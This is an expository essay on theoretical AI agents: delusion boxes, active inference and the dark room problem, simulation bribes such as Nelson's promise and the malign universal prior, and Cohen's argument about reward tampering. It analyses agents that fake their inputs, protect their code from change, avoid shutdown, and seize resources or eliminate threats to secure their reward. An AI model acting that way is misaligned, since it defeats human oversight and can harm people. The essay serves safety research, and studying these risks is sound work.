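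An agent that discounts future rewards more heavily will accept a more dangerous simulation. With a discount factor of 0.9, the highest acceptable risk inside the simulation rises from 0.0084 to about 0.076, because the agent gives little weight to rewards it might not live to receive. With a factor of 0.999, the agent gives those rewards more weight, and the highest acceptable risk falls to about 0.0023.

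The agent also has more reason to make the simulation safe before entering it. Suppose that the risk inside is 0.02, which is high enough to keep the agent out, but that it can reduce the risk to 0.005 by working on the building's locks and power supply for *n* steps. It earns nothing during this work and faces the usual risk outside. The plan is worth 0.98901^*n* · 66.9, where 0.98901 is the discount factor times the probability of surviving a step outside. Ten steps of preparation give a value of about 59.9, which is more than the value of staying outside permanently. The plan remains worthwhile for up to 18 steps. If the agent can keep earning 0.6 while it prepares, any finite amount of preparation is worthwhile, because it gives up no reward during the work and can then enter a simulation that is worth more than staying outside.

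If the agent can leave and re-enter the simulation at will, it can also check the outside world periodically. Suppose it looks outside on every tenth step, for a reward of 0.6 on that step, and this reduces its average risk from 0.02 to 0.005. This routine is worth about 64.4, more than staying outside and far more than staying inside without looking. The agent would therefore learn something about the outside world, but only about things that could threaten its simulation.

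### Agents that the environment can rewrite

Ring and Orseau study this conflict in a second model. In their original model, the agents that used the delusion box were immortal, so they had nothing to lose by using it. In the second model, the agent's code is part of the inner environment, which can read and write the code, while an infinitely fast machine outside the environment runs it. At each step the agent chooses a program for the box, an ordinary action and a new version of its own code. Its next observation includes its current code. The agent is mortal in the sense that a change to its code can leave it unable to pursue its original utility.

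Ring and Orseau define a survival agent, whose utility is 1 whenever its code is the same as at the start and 0 otherwise. They expect it to avoid using the delusion box to fake its observations, because it needs information about anything that might change its code and the box provides none. The exception is an environment that rewrites the code of agents that don't use the box.

They then argue that, at least in a special case, an optimal reward seeker behaves exactly like an optimal survival agent. In this case, the environment can change the reward seeker's code only by replacing it with a "simpleton" that always takes the same action and makes the box output 0. The agent sets its reward to 1 while its original code is running, and the reward falls to 0 once the simpleton takes over. The survival agent likewise gets its utility exactly when its code is intact. Both agents count the same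 future steps equally, so they make the same choices.

This result depends heavily on what the simpleton does. If it left the box set to 1, the rewards would continue after the original code had gone, and the reward seeker would have no reason to protect that code. Ring and Orseau also assume that the agent still receives information about the true reward in another part of its observation, so it never has to choose between faking its reward and watching for danger. The proof concerns an agent that already knows its environment, but Ring and Orseau consider it reasonable to expect similar behaviour from one that is still learning.

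The goal seeker has to choose between seeing the world accurately and faking its success, because faking success generally requires replacing its observations. Ring and Orseau think it will probably either look for a safe state and then use the box for long enough to reach its goal, or pursue the goal honestly unless that is more dangerous. It could make itself safe by hiding, negotiating with the environment or eliminating threats, which may harm anyone it considers a threat. In the numerical example, the agent makes itself safe by spending some steps on locks and power before entering the box.

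The prediction seeker is in a worse position. It receives no information from the world while the box feeds it predictable input, but looking outside to protect itself causes prediction errors and may also be dangerous. Ring and Orseau give it a different simpleton that lets all the real observations through. Replacement would therefore bring many errors, which gives the agent a reason to avoid being replaced. They don't claim this reason is always strong enough, and they suspect the agent will still find the box "quite appealing".

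Valuing survival doesn't guarantee that an agent will have an accurate view of the world either. Ring and Orseau describe an environment that deletes the agent's code for one step whenever the agent takes action 0, and then restores it. Once the survival agent considers this environment probable enough, it never takes action 0 again. If the world changes so that the action becomes harmless or even useful, the agent will never find out.

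The knowledge seeker must also survive, because it can't choose its actions intelligently after the environment has rewritten it. But survival alone doesn't give it what it values. Ring and Orseau show this with a simpler, related agent that scores 1 whenever an observation differs from its prediction. That agent may go a long time without scoring even if it stays intact.

### The dark room

Most of these agents value information only for what it adds to later observations. An agent might instead value information for its own sake as well as agreeable observations, and much of the work on such agents comes from neuroscience. According to predictive processing theories, the mind's core aim is to minimise errors in predicting its experience. In active inference, a related mathematical framework, agents minimise surprise. *Active inference* (Sajid, Ball and colleagues, 2019) defines surprise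 as −log P(*o*), where P(*o*) is the probability of an observation *o*. Using base-2 logarithms, an observation with probability 1/2 carries one bit of surprise, and one with probability 1/1,024 carries ten.

*The Dark Room Problem* (Sun and Firestone, 2020) revived a well-known objection to the idea that the mind's only goal is to avoid prediction errors. If that were true, people would seek out a dark, empty room and stay there, because nothing unpredictable happens in it. In fact, they soon find such places unbearable. The hypothetical person in the room resembles Ring and Orseau's prediction seeker, but needs no device to alter their senses.

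An agent that minimises only prediction error has no reason to leave a dark room when it gets hungry. Sun and Firestone argue that hunger there is highly predictable, because it gets steadily worse until the person dies.

A more promising answer is that surprise depends on the agent's model of itself as well as its model of the room. *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* distinguishes how unpredictable states are in the long term, H[*S*], from how unpredictable they are under a particular model *m*, H[*S*|*m*]. Most animals expect, innately or through learning, to be fed and hydrated, so a long stay in a dark room would surprise them greatly. *Active Inference. The Free Energy Principle in Mind, Brain, and Behavior* gives much the same answer to the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, who had repeated the objection. *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment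 systems* adds that a bat, unlike a human, might well expect to be in a dark room.

Sun and Firestone accept that this answer gets the agent out of the room, but they doubt it explains anything. If people leave dark rooms because they predict that they will leave, the same formula could account for whatever they did. Sun and Firestone compare the answer to the psychologist B. F. Skinner's claim that people talk to themselves because they find it reinforcing. Noam Chomsky objected that "reinforcement", used this way, no longer explained anything.

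In *Controlled Optimism*, Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark try to give the predictions more content by treating a goal as a prediction with high precision, which roughly means that the agent gives it a lot of weight against contrary evidence. Some predictions about bodily needs have high precision from birth, and others acquire it through habit or from parents and peers. Sun and Firestone, in *Optimism and Pessimism in the Predictive Brain*, summarise the idea as agents predicting full bellies and adequate hydration, and acting to make those predictions come true. *The Universal Optimism of the Self-Evidencing Mind* objects that "optimism" is the wrong word, because an agent that sought out dark rooms would be just as "optimistic" in expecting to sit in one.

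None of these answers was meant for an agent that can fake its sensory input, and they do little to prevent it from doing so. Sun and Firestone observe that a thirsty agent which predicts that it is drinking can remove the error either by drinking or by giving up the prediction. A delusion box would give it a third option, simulating the sensations of drinking. Assigning the prediction high precision stops the agent from giving it up, but doesn't favour real water over the imitation if both produce the same signals. Similarly, an agent that leaves a dark room because it expects to observe a comfortable house could settle for a simulation of one. Dehydration might still kill the thirsty agent, but that is again a question of risk, and a machine could have someone recharge its battery while it stays in the box.

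### Expected free energy

In *Curious Inferences*, Seth, Millidge and colleagues instead answer the objection by appealing to curiosity. To keep surprise low over a long period, an agent has to learn how the world works, even if this means more errors for a while. Sun and Firestone had already objected that people also ride rollercoasters and read poetry, which don't seem to reduce prediction error in the long run. Seth and colleagues concede that their approach may not explain such behaviour in detail, but they offer a formula, expected free energy, that can be used to derive testable predictions.

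Free energy is an upper limit on surprise that an agent can calculate from its own beliefs. Expected free energy extends this to observations that the agent has not yet made. One common way to write it for an action *a* is

*G*(*a*) = −E[log C(*o*)] − E[D(Q(*s*|*o*, *a*) ‖ Q(*s*|*a*))],

and the agent favours actions with a low *G*. E is an average over the observations that the agent expects after *a*.

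C(*o*) expresses the agent's preferences as probabilities, so the agent treats observations it likes as likely. Sajid and colleagues derive these probabilities from utilities, so that one extra unit of utility makes an observation about 2.7 times as probable. They treat reward as just another observation the agent may prefer. Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference*, likewise represent an agent's desires as preferences over observations. If the formula stopped after −E[log C(*o*)], it would describe an agent that values only its observations.

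The rest of the formula is the expected information gain. Q(*s*|*a*) is what the agent expects the hidden state to be after the action, and Q(*s*|*o*, *a*) is what it would believe after also seeing *o*. D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the updated belief moves from the original one, and is zero if the belief hasn't changed. Da Costa, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Active Inference as a Model of Agency*, call the average of log C(*o*) extrinsic value and the information gain intrinsic value.

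In an example with invented numbers, an agent prefers a warm room, with C = 0.9 for a reading of "warm" and 0.1 for "cold". A simulation always shows "warm", so its preference term is −log₂ 0.9, or about 0.15 bits, and the agent learns nothing from it. The real thermometer shows each reading half the time, which gives a preference term of about 1.74 bits. The agent stays outside the simulation only if it expects to learn more than about 1.58 bits per step by doing so, for instance from parts of its observations it has no preference about. If C were 0.99 for "warm" and 0.01 for "cold", the threshold would be about 3.31 bits.

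An agent that is learning fixed facts, such as the layout of a town, gains less and less information as it approaches certainty, and at some point the simulation's better experience outweighs what the agent could still learn. Facts that keep changing, such as the weather or the positions of other people, can keep providing information for as long as the agent remains unsure of them.

Da Costa and colleagues also write expected free energy as the sum of risk and ambiguity:

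*G*(*a*) = D(Q(*s*|*a*) ‖ C(*s*)) + E[H(P(*o*|*s*))].

This version is at least as large as the other one and can be larger. Risk, the D term, is the gap between the states of the world the agent predicts and the states it prefers. Ambiguity, the H term, is how unpredictable the observation would be even if the agent knew the state. Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri (2025), in *Prior preferences in active inference agents*, subtract two further terms for novelty. One is the information the agent expects to gain about how states produce observations, and the other concerns how actions change states.

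An agent can treat a simulation quite differently under the two versions. Risk depends on preferences over states. If those are states of the outside world, the agent has a reason to refuse a simulated journey that leaves it in the depot, and in this respect it is a world-valuing agent. Torresan and colleagues also define preferences over states, but for an agent that observes the state directly, so that preferring a state amounts to preferring an observation.

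Minimizing ambiguity provides no such protection. *On the Minimal Theory of Consciousness Implicit in Active Inference* (2024) gives turning on the light in a dark room as an example of reducing ambiguity. The example works if the darkness leaves the agent with vague, unreliable impressions. But if the room looks equally black whatever is in it, the observation is perfectly predictable given the state, and ambiguity is already zero, as it is for a box that outputs endless zeros.

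Whether the formula makes an agent curious depends on what it uses in place of the agent's preferences. According to *Sophisticated Inference* (2020), expected free energy reduces to information gain if preferences are ignored. The agent then resembles the knowledge seeker KL-KSA. *What does the free energy principle tell us about the brain?* (2019) examines a form of the formula that also penalises variable observations, and finds that it matches information gain only if the agent's beliefs are exact and the outcomes of its actions are certain. Otherwise, the agent favours observations that are both informative and predictable.

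The artificial agent in *Free Energy Projective Simulation (FEPS)* (2024) sometimes wanders without a goal, and the usual rule would then have it choose the actions from which it expects to learn least. This is the dark room problem again. To make the agent curious, its designers had to adjust the rule with a scaling parameter that controls how strongly expected information gain influences its choices. Seth and colleagues' answer therefore does not hold for every agent that minimises expected free energy.

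### When a simulation satisfies curiosity

An agent with a working information term will leave a dark room, but it might still enter a more interesting simulation. Suppose the agent that prefers warmth can choose between several simulations. One always shows "warm" and has an expected free energy of about 0.15 bits. Another shows "warm" at random nine times out of ten. It matches the agent's preferences more closely, but its expected free energy is worse, at about 0.47 bits, because the agent sometimes sees "cold" and learns nothing from it.

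In a third simulation, the mixture of readings is the same, but each reading reveals a hidden fact about a simulated house, such as whether its boiler is running. The agent now gains about 0.47 bits of information per step, which cancels the penalty for the cold readings and reduces expected free energy to zero. If the real thermometer reveals one bit per step about a real boiler, expected free energy in the outside world is about 0.74 bits, so the agent prefers the simulated house.

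To satisfy an agent's curiosity, a simulation therefore needs regularities or hidden facts that the agent can discover. Variety alone is not enough, just as KL-KSA has no lasting reason to watch random bits. *Novelty or Surprise?* uses a television screen full of white noise to illustrate the same difference between improbable and informative observations.

The agent's choice also depends on which facts *s* covers. If designers restrict *s* to the world outside the simulation, the agent gains no information by exploring a simulated house. The information term is then zero for a simulation that cuts the agent off, and the agent stays outside as long as it learns enough there to make up for less agreeable observations. But an agent that learns its own model may let *s* stand for whatever causes its input. Such an agent finds facts about a simulated boiler as informative as facts about a real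 one, so it can fully satisfy its curiosity while its view of the outside world becomes less accurate.

An agent may also learn less from a simulation it wrote itself, because it knows the program. With unlimited computing power, it could work out everything a deterministic program would show it and would learn nothing by watching. A real agent can't do this, and may discover a good deal by running a program whose consequences it couldn't foresee. If someone else wrote the simulation, even an agent with unlimited computing power could learn from it.

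## Simulations run by someone else

An agent that builds its own simulation chooses what it will observe there. If someone else runs the simulation, that operator chooses the observations and can make good ones depend on what the agent does. If the agent knows it is in the real world, the operator might offer to simulate it. The agent might also suspect that it is already in a simulation whose operator rewards certain actions.

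Suppose an operator promises a delivery robot a simulated life at maximum reward if it unlocks a door. A robot that values observations would assess this offer much as it would assess a simulation it ran itself, by comparing the extra reward with the risk that the rewards will stop. One new risk is that the operator may break the promise. The robot must also work out whether the simulated observations would be its own. If the operator moves its program into the simulation and shuts down the original, its history continues only there. If the operator copies the program and leaves the original running, its history continues in both places, and the value of the offer depends on how much probability the robot assigns to each.

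An agent that suspects it is already in a simulation has no such choice between worlds. Its history so far would be the same in the real world as in the simulation, so it cannot tell from its observations which one it is in. Some of the programs that an agent like AIXI still considers possible describe the real world and others describe a simulation of it, and the agent counts a reward of 1 the same under both.

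As an invented example, suppose the agent assigns a probability of 0.05 to being in a simulation. Complying with the operator's wishes gains it 1 in the simulation but loses it 0.04 in the real world, where the action is slightly wasteful and goes unrewarded. The expected gain from complying is 0.05 · 1 = 0.05 and the expected loss is 0.95 · 0.04 = 0.038, so the agent complies, although it is 95% sure that it is in the real world. If the loss were 0.06, the expected loss would be 0.057 and the agent would refuse.

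The operator can't offer an unlimited prize if rewards have a maximum. If the maximum is 1 per step and the discount factor is 0.99, an agent that expects 0.6 at every step expects a discounted total of 60, and no simulation can give it more than 100. The operator can't bribe an agent that has already tampered with its sensors and receives 1 at every step, but can threaten it more easily, because it has 100 to lose.

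### Nelson's promise

In 2007, the blogger Rolf Nelson proposed using this kind of suspicion to restrain a hostile AI. In his example, the AI wants to calculate a number to 400 decimal places and is about to turn the whole Earth into computer hardware to do so. People promise in advance that if they manage to build a friendly AI instead, they will later simulate the hostile one and give it the observations it would have had. If the simulated AI tries to destroy humanity, they will shut it down before it finishes the calculation. If it holds back, they will let it finish. A real hostile AI that has read the promise can't be certain that it isn't the simulated one.

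Suppose, using invented numbers, that the real AI would finish its calculation with probability 0.99 if it destroyed humanity and 0.90 if it didn't. Let *p* be its probability of being in the simulation. Its probability of finishing is (1 − *p*) · 0.90 + *p* if it holds back and (1 − *p*) · 0.99 if it attacks, so it holds back if *p* is above about 0.083. The promise works here because the AI wants something modest that it can nearly always get without attacking anyone.

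People making the promise now don't have to know how best to word it. Nelson, whose later post *Things that could go wrong (version 2)* (2012) lists weaknesses in the plan, also drafted an "Open Promise". Under it, people would ask a future AI to work out which promise would have been most useful, and then keep that one. Keeping it should take no more than about 0.00001 of the resources they have by then. Nelson would consider it worthwhile even if it only reduced the chance of humanity's destruction from 50% to just under 49.9995%.

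The philosopher Adam Elga had analysed a similar case in 2004, in which the villain Dr. Evil learns that someone has made a duplicate of him and will torture it unless it surrenders. Elga concluded that Dr. Evil should surrender, but was "not entirely comfortable" with this conclusion. Nelson suspected that Elga himself wouldn't give in. *Message to Any Future AI*, a later article addressed to AI systems, builds on Nelson's idea. It argues that its reader is probably in a simulation, with an unknown number of levels, that tests whether the reader is benevolent towards humans.

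Nelson acknowledges many weaknesses in the proposal. People might not bother to keep the promise, or might keep it in a trivial way. Simulating a hostile AI could be expensive, could violate future ethical rules about creating intelligence, and could give the AI a chance to escape. An AI might also destroy the world before it thinks about simulations.

### The malign universal prior

Nelson's operators announce what they will do. In 2016, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued that an agent like AIXI might give substantial weight to simulations even if no one in its own world promised anything. His argument concerns the universal prior, or Solomonoff prior, which weights programs by their length, as AIXI does. Solomonoff induction uses this prior to predict data. Christiano claims that the prior is "malign", meaning that beings inside some of its programs could deliberately manipulate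 its predictions.

Mark Xu (2020), in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, gives a fuller account of the argument, which rests on these premises:

1. Some very short programs simulate whole universes in which intelligent beings evolve.
2. Some of these beings want to influence other universes and realise that the program containing them has weight in the universal prior.
3. They can control the part of their universe that the program reads off as its output.
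4. They can make that output match an agent's data for as long as they like, and then change it at a moment of their choosing.
5. The program that contains them has enough weight, compared with honest programs that fit the same data, to affect the agent's decision.

The universal prior allows such programs because it penalises length but not running time. Xu's example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to a simple rule. He guesses that the rule, a starting pattern that leads to intelligent life and an instruction for reading off one cell might together take 16 bytes, and that a realistic range for such universes is 10 to 1,000 bytes. He thinks it takes at least a million bytes to describe a situation in which someone uses this prior to make an important decision. Any program that predicts the data must account for that information somehow, so the universe's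 laws add little to the total.

These numbers are very rough. Xu says he is no expert on the starting pattern, and nobody has shown that a pattern in an 8-by-8 square could lead to intelligent life. But the argument requires only one suitable universe, and that universe could be a good deal more complicated than the Game of Life without changing the comparison much.

Xu uses an invented programming language to illustrate how the shortest description of one universe could run through another. The language ignores any character outside quotation marks unless the programmer types it ten times in a row. The shortest way to write almost any long program in this language is to type a single command, repeating each character ten times, that runs an ordinary Python program in quotation marks. Any security feature of the new language that Python lacks would then offer no protection.

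The beings can also concentrate on predicting data for agents that face important decisions and whose version of the prior favours the beings' universe. Xu estimates that between one in a million and one in a billion versions are suitable, and that one decision in a thousand is important. By ignoring all other cases, the beings gain a factor of between a billion and a trillion in weight, or about 30 to 40 bits of program length. An honest program gets no such advantage and must use bits to single out the agent's camera from everything else in its universe.

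Xu argues that a program that predicts correctly and later turns malicious need not be longer than one that stays honest, because nobody has to write in the switch. The program contains only the laws and starting conditions of a universe, and the inhabitants of that universe come up with the plan themselves.

If the agent is AIXI, the beings' program also outputs the agent's rewards, so they can reward it for an action they want, such as running software they have designed. The agent is then in the same position as the agent that complied in the example above, except that it takes the simulation seriously because of its prior rather than anyone's announcement.

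### What the error bound allows

Solomonoff induction has a performance guarantee that seems to rule this out. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) states that, for any sequence of bits a deterministic program can produce, the number of wrong predictions is at most a multiple of the sequence's Kolmogorov complexity, the length of its shortest program. The reasoning is the same as for Ring and Orseau's prediction seeker. If the true program is K bits long, a predictor that always picks the bit with more weight behind it makes at most K mistakes.

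This limit holds however many predictions the predictor makes, and simulators who cause a mistake lose the program they used to cause it. But the limit doesn't restrict when mistakes occur, so simulators could wait until the most important decision to cause one.

The simulations may not even need to cause a mistake. In the example with a 0.05 probability of being in a simulation, the agent changed its action even though it still considered the real outcome much more likely. The predictor's total surprise, measured in bits, is also at most K. Giving the true observation a probability of 0.95 instead of 1 adds about 0.074 bits, so K = 1,000 allows about 13,500 such occasions.

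*Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* describes a use of Solomonoff induction in which people feed a predictor data from a sensor and ask it for the bits that a human in a sealed room will produce after thinking for a year. They get the answer a year early, but if it is false, they may act on it long before the human comes out.

Acting on predictions weakens the guarantee in another way. The bound assumes that some program could produce the data. If people or machines act on a Solomonoff predictor's outputs, and their actions affect later data, those data depend on a procedure that no program can carry out. The prior may then contain no true program to limit the number of mistakes.

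AIXI partly avoids this because its candidate programs take its actions as given. It can learn to predict what follows the actions it takes, but it gets no data on what would have followed other actions, so false predictions about those can survive indefinitely. Suppose one candidate predicts that the agent will receive zero reward forever if it disobeys a certain command. If the agent always obeys, that prediction is never tested, and the candidate never loses weight for it.

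Cole Wyeth (2025) notes in *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument* and the discussion beneath it that threats may remain credible for longer than promises. An agent that complies to earn a reward soon finds out whether the reward arrives. If it doesn't, the agent drops the hypothesis after complying only once. A commenter objects that once may be enough, since the simulators could ask for something irreversible, such as building a copy of one of them or handing over all power.

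### Whether the simulators could do it

*A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (Neth, 2022) explains that the universal prior is uncomputable. The prior also depends on the choice of universal Turing machine, which is roughly the programming language used to measure a program's length. Because the prior is uncomputable, beings inside a computable universe can't calculate the prior they are trying to influence or exactly simulate anyone who uses it.

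The simulators could work out which outputs would be simple to describe and which decisions would be worth influencing without running the agent, just as people can prove theorems about AIXI without being able to run it. Matching the agent's data exactly until the chosen moment would be harder, because it requires a detailed simulation of the agent's surroundings. Xu accepts that the simulators might prefer to use their computing power for something else, but replies that they could share much of the computation across many target universes, and that some civilisations may have so much computing power that the amount needed hardly matters.

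The agent's designers could make the simulators' work harder. Xu suggests using very precise historical data to choose the programming language, so that predicting the choice would require simulating that history. Another option is the speed prior, which also penalises running time, reducing the weight of programs that must simulate billions of years before producing anything useful. Xu is not sure this would be enough, because a fast program can search for and run a slower one that has its own goals.

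Any real machine would have to approximate the universal prior, and much depends on which approximation it uses. A commenter beneath Wyeth's post proposes considering only programs up to a certain length and running time. The error bound then still holds relative to any good predictor within those limits. Others reply that such limits would usually exclude the actual universe as a hypothesis, because simulating it takes far too long. The procedure would instead find some efficient program for making predictions, and if that program had goals, it could choose its errors carefully and stay well within the bound. The disagreement is unresolved, and it has become less about alien civilisations than about whether a search for good predictors might find one with its own goals.

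### Wyeth's change of mind

Wyeth originally thought that reasoning from the universal prior is correct, so if the prior gives a high probability to being in a simulation, people should take that possibility seriously too, and there is no attack. He partly changed his mind after conversations at a conference on agent foundations, because he came to see a specific mistake in the prior. Solomonoff induction doesn't assume that it is running on a computer or that its data come from something that makes decisions. It would treat data from the inside of a star or a cloud of dust the same way.

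Wyeth calls the agent's universe Predictoria and the simulators' universe Adversaria. The honest hypothesis must describe Predictoria's laws and specify where in Predictoria the data come from, while the rival hypothesis must describe Adversaria's laws and specify which simulation produces the data. The simulators only have a reason to simulate decision makers, so the rival hypothesis can single out the agent's planet without separately specifying most of the information needed to do so. Wyeth had previously believed that it would have to specify this information, which would cancel any advantage it had.

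Wei Dai, whom Wyeth quotes, considers a case where both universes have the same laws and differ only in their starting conditions. Adversaria's simulation technology then develops naturally as the program runs and needs no separate description, so the two hypotheses are about equally long. Dai adds that a civilisation could run a trillion such simulations. But pointing to one simulation among a trillion takes about 40 bits, which reduces the weight of each by a factor of about a trillion, so running more of them adds less to the simulation hypothesis's total weight than it seems to.

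Adversaria must also fit its intervention into a short description. There are fewer than 2^30 programs of 29 bits or less, so at most one in 1,024 of the first 2^40 moments can have a description that short. Wyeth concludes that moments simple enough for an intervention become rare, and that Predictoria should eventually learn that it isn't in this kind of simulation. That could take many years, though, and until then the worry might still influence Predictoria's important decisions.

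Vanessa Kosoy, in a review beneath Xu's post, also traces the problem to how the agent forms its hypotheses. If each hypothesis has to predict the agent's own observations, it must explain why those observations come from this agent and not from something else in the universe. A simulation explains this simply, because its operator chose to simulate the agent. Kosoy considers the problem more general than Wyeth does, and expects it to affect any sufficiently powerful AI that prefers simple explanations and frames its hypotheses this way.

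Wyeth still guesses that the universal prior is not malign in practice. The argument that it is malign requires Adversaria to be simple, develop intelligent life fairly early, have enormous computing power and contain beings who care a great deal about other universes. He compares the argument to telling a thinking being that a thinking God probably created it and will punish it for disobedience. His assessment seems fair on the evidence so far. The argument's premises are consistent with one another, but nobody has derived the weight of the malign programs from the mathematics of the prior, and the estimates of program length are guesses.

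### Rivals and refusals

Simulators with different aims might cancel out each other's influence on the agent. In the numerical example, suppose that a second operator gives a reward of 1 for refusing to comply. Suppose also that the agent assigns this operator's simulation a probability of 0.0125, a quarter of the first operator's, and reduces the probability of being in the real world by the same amount. The expected gain from complying, 0.05, then equals the expected loss, 0.0125 + 0.9375 · 0.04 = 0.05, so the agent is indifferent.

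Xu doubts that such a balance would be common under the universal prior. A universe whose program is 10 bits shorter has 1,024 times the weight, so the simplest universe may dominate, and civilisations in others of comparable weight may not care about the same decision. If a hundred equally influential civilisations did want different things, each could decide to act with a probability of 1%, so that they all avoid a pointless contest. Wyeth considers such coordination another obstacle, because beings in computable universes may find it hard to reason about one another. He allows that simulators might have enough in common to push in a similar direction without coordinating.

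An agent could also adopt a policy of ignoring any reward or threat that comes from a possible simulation. Nelson lists this as a way his own plan could fail, and says that humans never seem to change their behaviour because of simulation arguments. A commenter on Wyeth's post thinks that much of the problem lies in how agents make decisions, not in their beliefs. If simulators only simulate agents that would give in, an agent that never gives in has less reason to believe it is in a simulation.

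The reply in that exchange is that an agent needs beliefs about its situation before it can choose anything. Its model of the world begins to predict that most of the available actions will have terrible results, and nothing marks those predictions as coming from malign hypotheses. An agent that ignored every prediction of terrible results would also ignore real dangers.

A known policy of refusal is more useful against threats than against bribes. The operator gains nothing by threatening an agent that is certain to refuse, so the policy may prevent threats. But an observation-valuing agent has no reason to refuse a bribe it is likely enough to receive, because complying makes it better off by its own standard. AIXI can't adopt the policy in any case, because it chooses the action with the highest expected reward under its current beliefs.

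### Whether world-valuing agents are immune

A world-valuing agent whose aims concern only the real world would reject the bribe in the numerical example. Suppose a car values a passenger's arrival at a real station. If the car is in a simulation, a high reward doesn't bring anyone to that station, so the gain of 1 becomes 0. Complying still has an expected loss of 0.038 in the real world, so the car refuses.

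If the car also cares about simulated passengers, whether it complies depends on how much. Let *w* be the value it gives to a simulated gain, compared with the same gain in the real world. It complies if 0.05 · *w* is greater than 0.038, so *w* must be above 0.76. If it considered a simulation as likely as the real world, any *w* above 0.04 would be enough. Caring about simulations need not be a design error, since simulated passengers might have experiences that matter, but it lets an operator offer simulated gains in exchange for compliance. Nelson's hostile AI is an extreme case, because a correct calculation is just as correct inside a simulation.

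An operator could also reward such a car with something it values, by driving a real passenger to a real station outside the simulation. A car that can't be influenced by such offers can still be misled. If it uses a Solomonoff predictor to find out which action will get the passenger to the station, simulators who control the answer could recommend whatever action suits them. They wouldn't have to offer the car anything, because it would believe it was doing its job.

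To protect an agent from all simulators, designers might define its goals to apply only outside simulations. A simulated bribe would then have no value to the agent, but people would also be unable to restrain it with a promise like Nelson's. Nelson lists such goals among the things that would make an AI "deterrence-proof".

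## Whether trained agents come to value their inputs

The idealised agents discussed so far fake their observations because their utility functions reward it. Nobody writes such a function into a modern neural network. Training adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, but does not settle what it will try to achieve. Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne argue that a sufficiently advanced agent would still try to control its reward signal. Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, argues that reward shapes an agent's behaviour but does not usually become what the agent wants.

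### Two explanations of the same rewards

*Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) analyses an idealised agent that has to learn its goal from what it observes. In an interview on the podcast Hear This Idea, *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen explains the argument using a magic box that displays a number between 0 and 1, which correctly measures how good the world is. A camera films the display, a program reads the number from the image, and the agent receives that number as its reward. Because the box is always right, no later failure can be due to a badly chosen measure.

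The agent must work out what its reward depends on. Reward might equal the number on the box, which Cohen calls the distal model, or the number the camera records, the proximal model. If nothing has ever come between the box and the camera, both models fit all the agent's past data equally well.

The agent can tell the two models apart by holding a piece of paper with a different number in front of the camera. Its reward then matches the number on the paper, which refutes the distal model. A further experiment might show that reward depends on a wire behind the camera, but that would only move the source of reward closer to the agent. No observation can refute the idea that reward depends on the signal, because the agent receives reward only through the signal.

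Cohen's argument uses six assumptions:

1. A sufficiently advanced agent forms hypotheses about where its reward comes from at least as well as a human would.
2. It plans rationally under uncertainty, so it understands the value of information.
3. It doesn't start out considering the distal model far more plausible than the proximal one.
4. It can test the models cheaply.
5. Its range of actions is rich enough that some course of action would give it lasting control over its reward, even against people who try to stop it.
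6. It can beat a less capable opponent in any game that it is possible to win.

The first four assumptions lead the agent to run the test, and the other two let it act on the result. Cohen supports the first assumption by imagining an agent that plays a long series of video games, for 50 rounds each. To do well, it has to guess early what earns points in each game, test its guesses and use what it learns. The second assumption can fail, and Cohen has designed an agent that violates it, but he expects ordinary progress in reinforcement learning to produce agents that satisfy it.

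The first half of the argument depends most on the third assumption, which Cohen thinks fails for a chess program. "I get reward when I win" is much simpler than a model that includes the Earth, a computer and people who could interfere with it, so the program would have no reason to test the more complicated model. But an agent whose work already requires it to understand computers and cameras needs to add very little to represent the proximal model.

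The third and fourth assumptions also depend on each other, because an experiment sacrifices little expected reward only if it is both quick and unlikely to be noticed. As an invented example, suppose an agent with a discount factor of 0.99 earns 0.6 per step honestly and could earn 1 per step if it controlled the signal. To test this, it must give up one step's reward. The test is worthwhile if the agent assigns the proximal model a probability above about 1.5%. If the test also carries a 10% risk that people notice and shut the agent down, the threshold rises to about 18%.

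One of the interviewers suggests showing the agent some papered-over readings during training and telling it that they don't count. Cohen replies that people would need a way to tell it, such as a button that cancels a reward. The proximal model then becomes "reward is what the camera sees, unless someone presses the button", which still fits all the data but is slightly more complicated. Cohen wants researchers to find out whether enough such complications could keep an agent from taking the proximal model seriously.

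### Whether a wireheaded agent is harmless

Cohen and his co-authors argue that an agent that has secured its reward still gains by protecting the signal. In an article for The Decoder, they write that it would never stop trying to raise the probability that the camera sees a 1 forever, because more energy could always reduce the risk from asteroids, cosmic rays or people. The University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans* describes the result as competition for resources that leaves people without energy to grow food.

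The agent could change a line of its own code so that its reward is always 1. Cohen argues that this would not be enough to secure the reward, because people might notice and switch the agent off. This reasoning resembles Ring and Orseau's comparison of a reward seeker to an agent that values only survival.

Cohen doesn't expect other AI systems to provide much protection against an agent trying to take control of its reward. If those systems would also take control of their own rewards given the chance, a more capable agent could offer to secure maximum reward for all of them, and they would have no reason to refuse. But he doubts that the argument applies to agents that are only moderately advanced. An agent that can't overcome human resistance risks being shut down if it does anything that looks bad, so tampering openly would be a poor way to maximise its long-term reward.

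An agent that wants slightly more certainty about its future rewards would not necessarily seek unlimited resources. Suppose an agent with a discount factor of 0.99 already receives a reward of 1 at every step, with a one-in-a-million chance per step of losing the signal for good. If seizing more resources cut that risk to one in ten million, its expected total would rise from about 99.990 to 99.999, a gain of about 0.009. The agent would lose more than that by accepting a reward of 0.99 instead of 1 for a single step. It would also refuse any plan for seizing the resources that had more than about a 1-in-11,000 chance of ending its rewards, which rules out most attempts to take a power station by force.

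A more patient agent, with a discount factor of 0.999999, would choose differently. The same reduction in risk raises its expected total from about 500,000 to 909,000, and it would accept a 45% chance of immediate failure for it. The conclusion depends on a very long planning horizon, on resources that keep reducing the risk however many the agent already has, and on the agent being able to take them without creating a larger risk. Cohen says an agent whose rewards are almost certain has reason to avoid doing things that have never been done before, such as taking its own computer apart. The same caution could stop it from expanding further.

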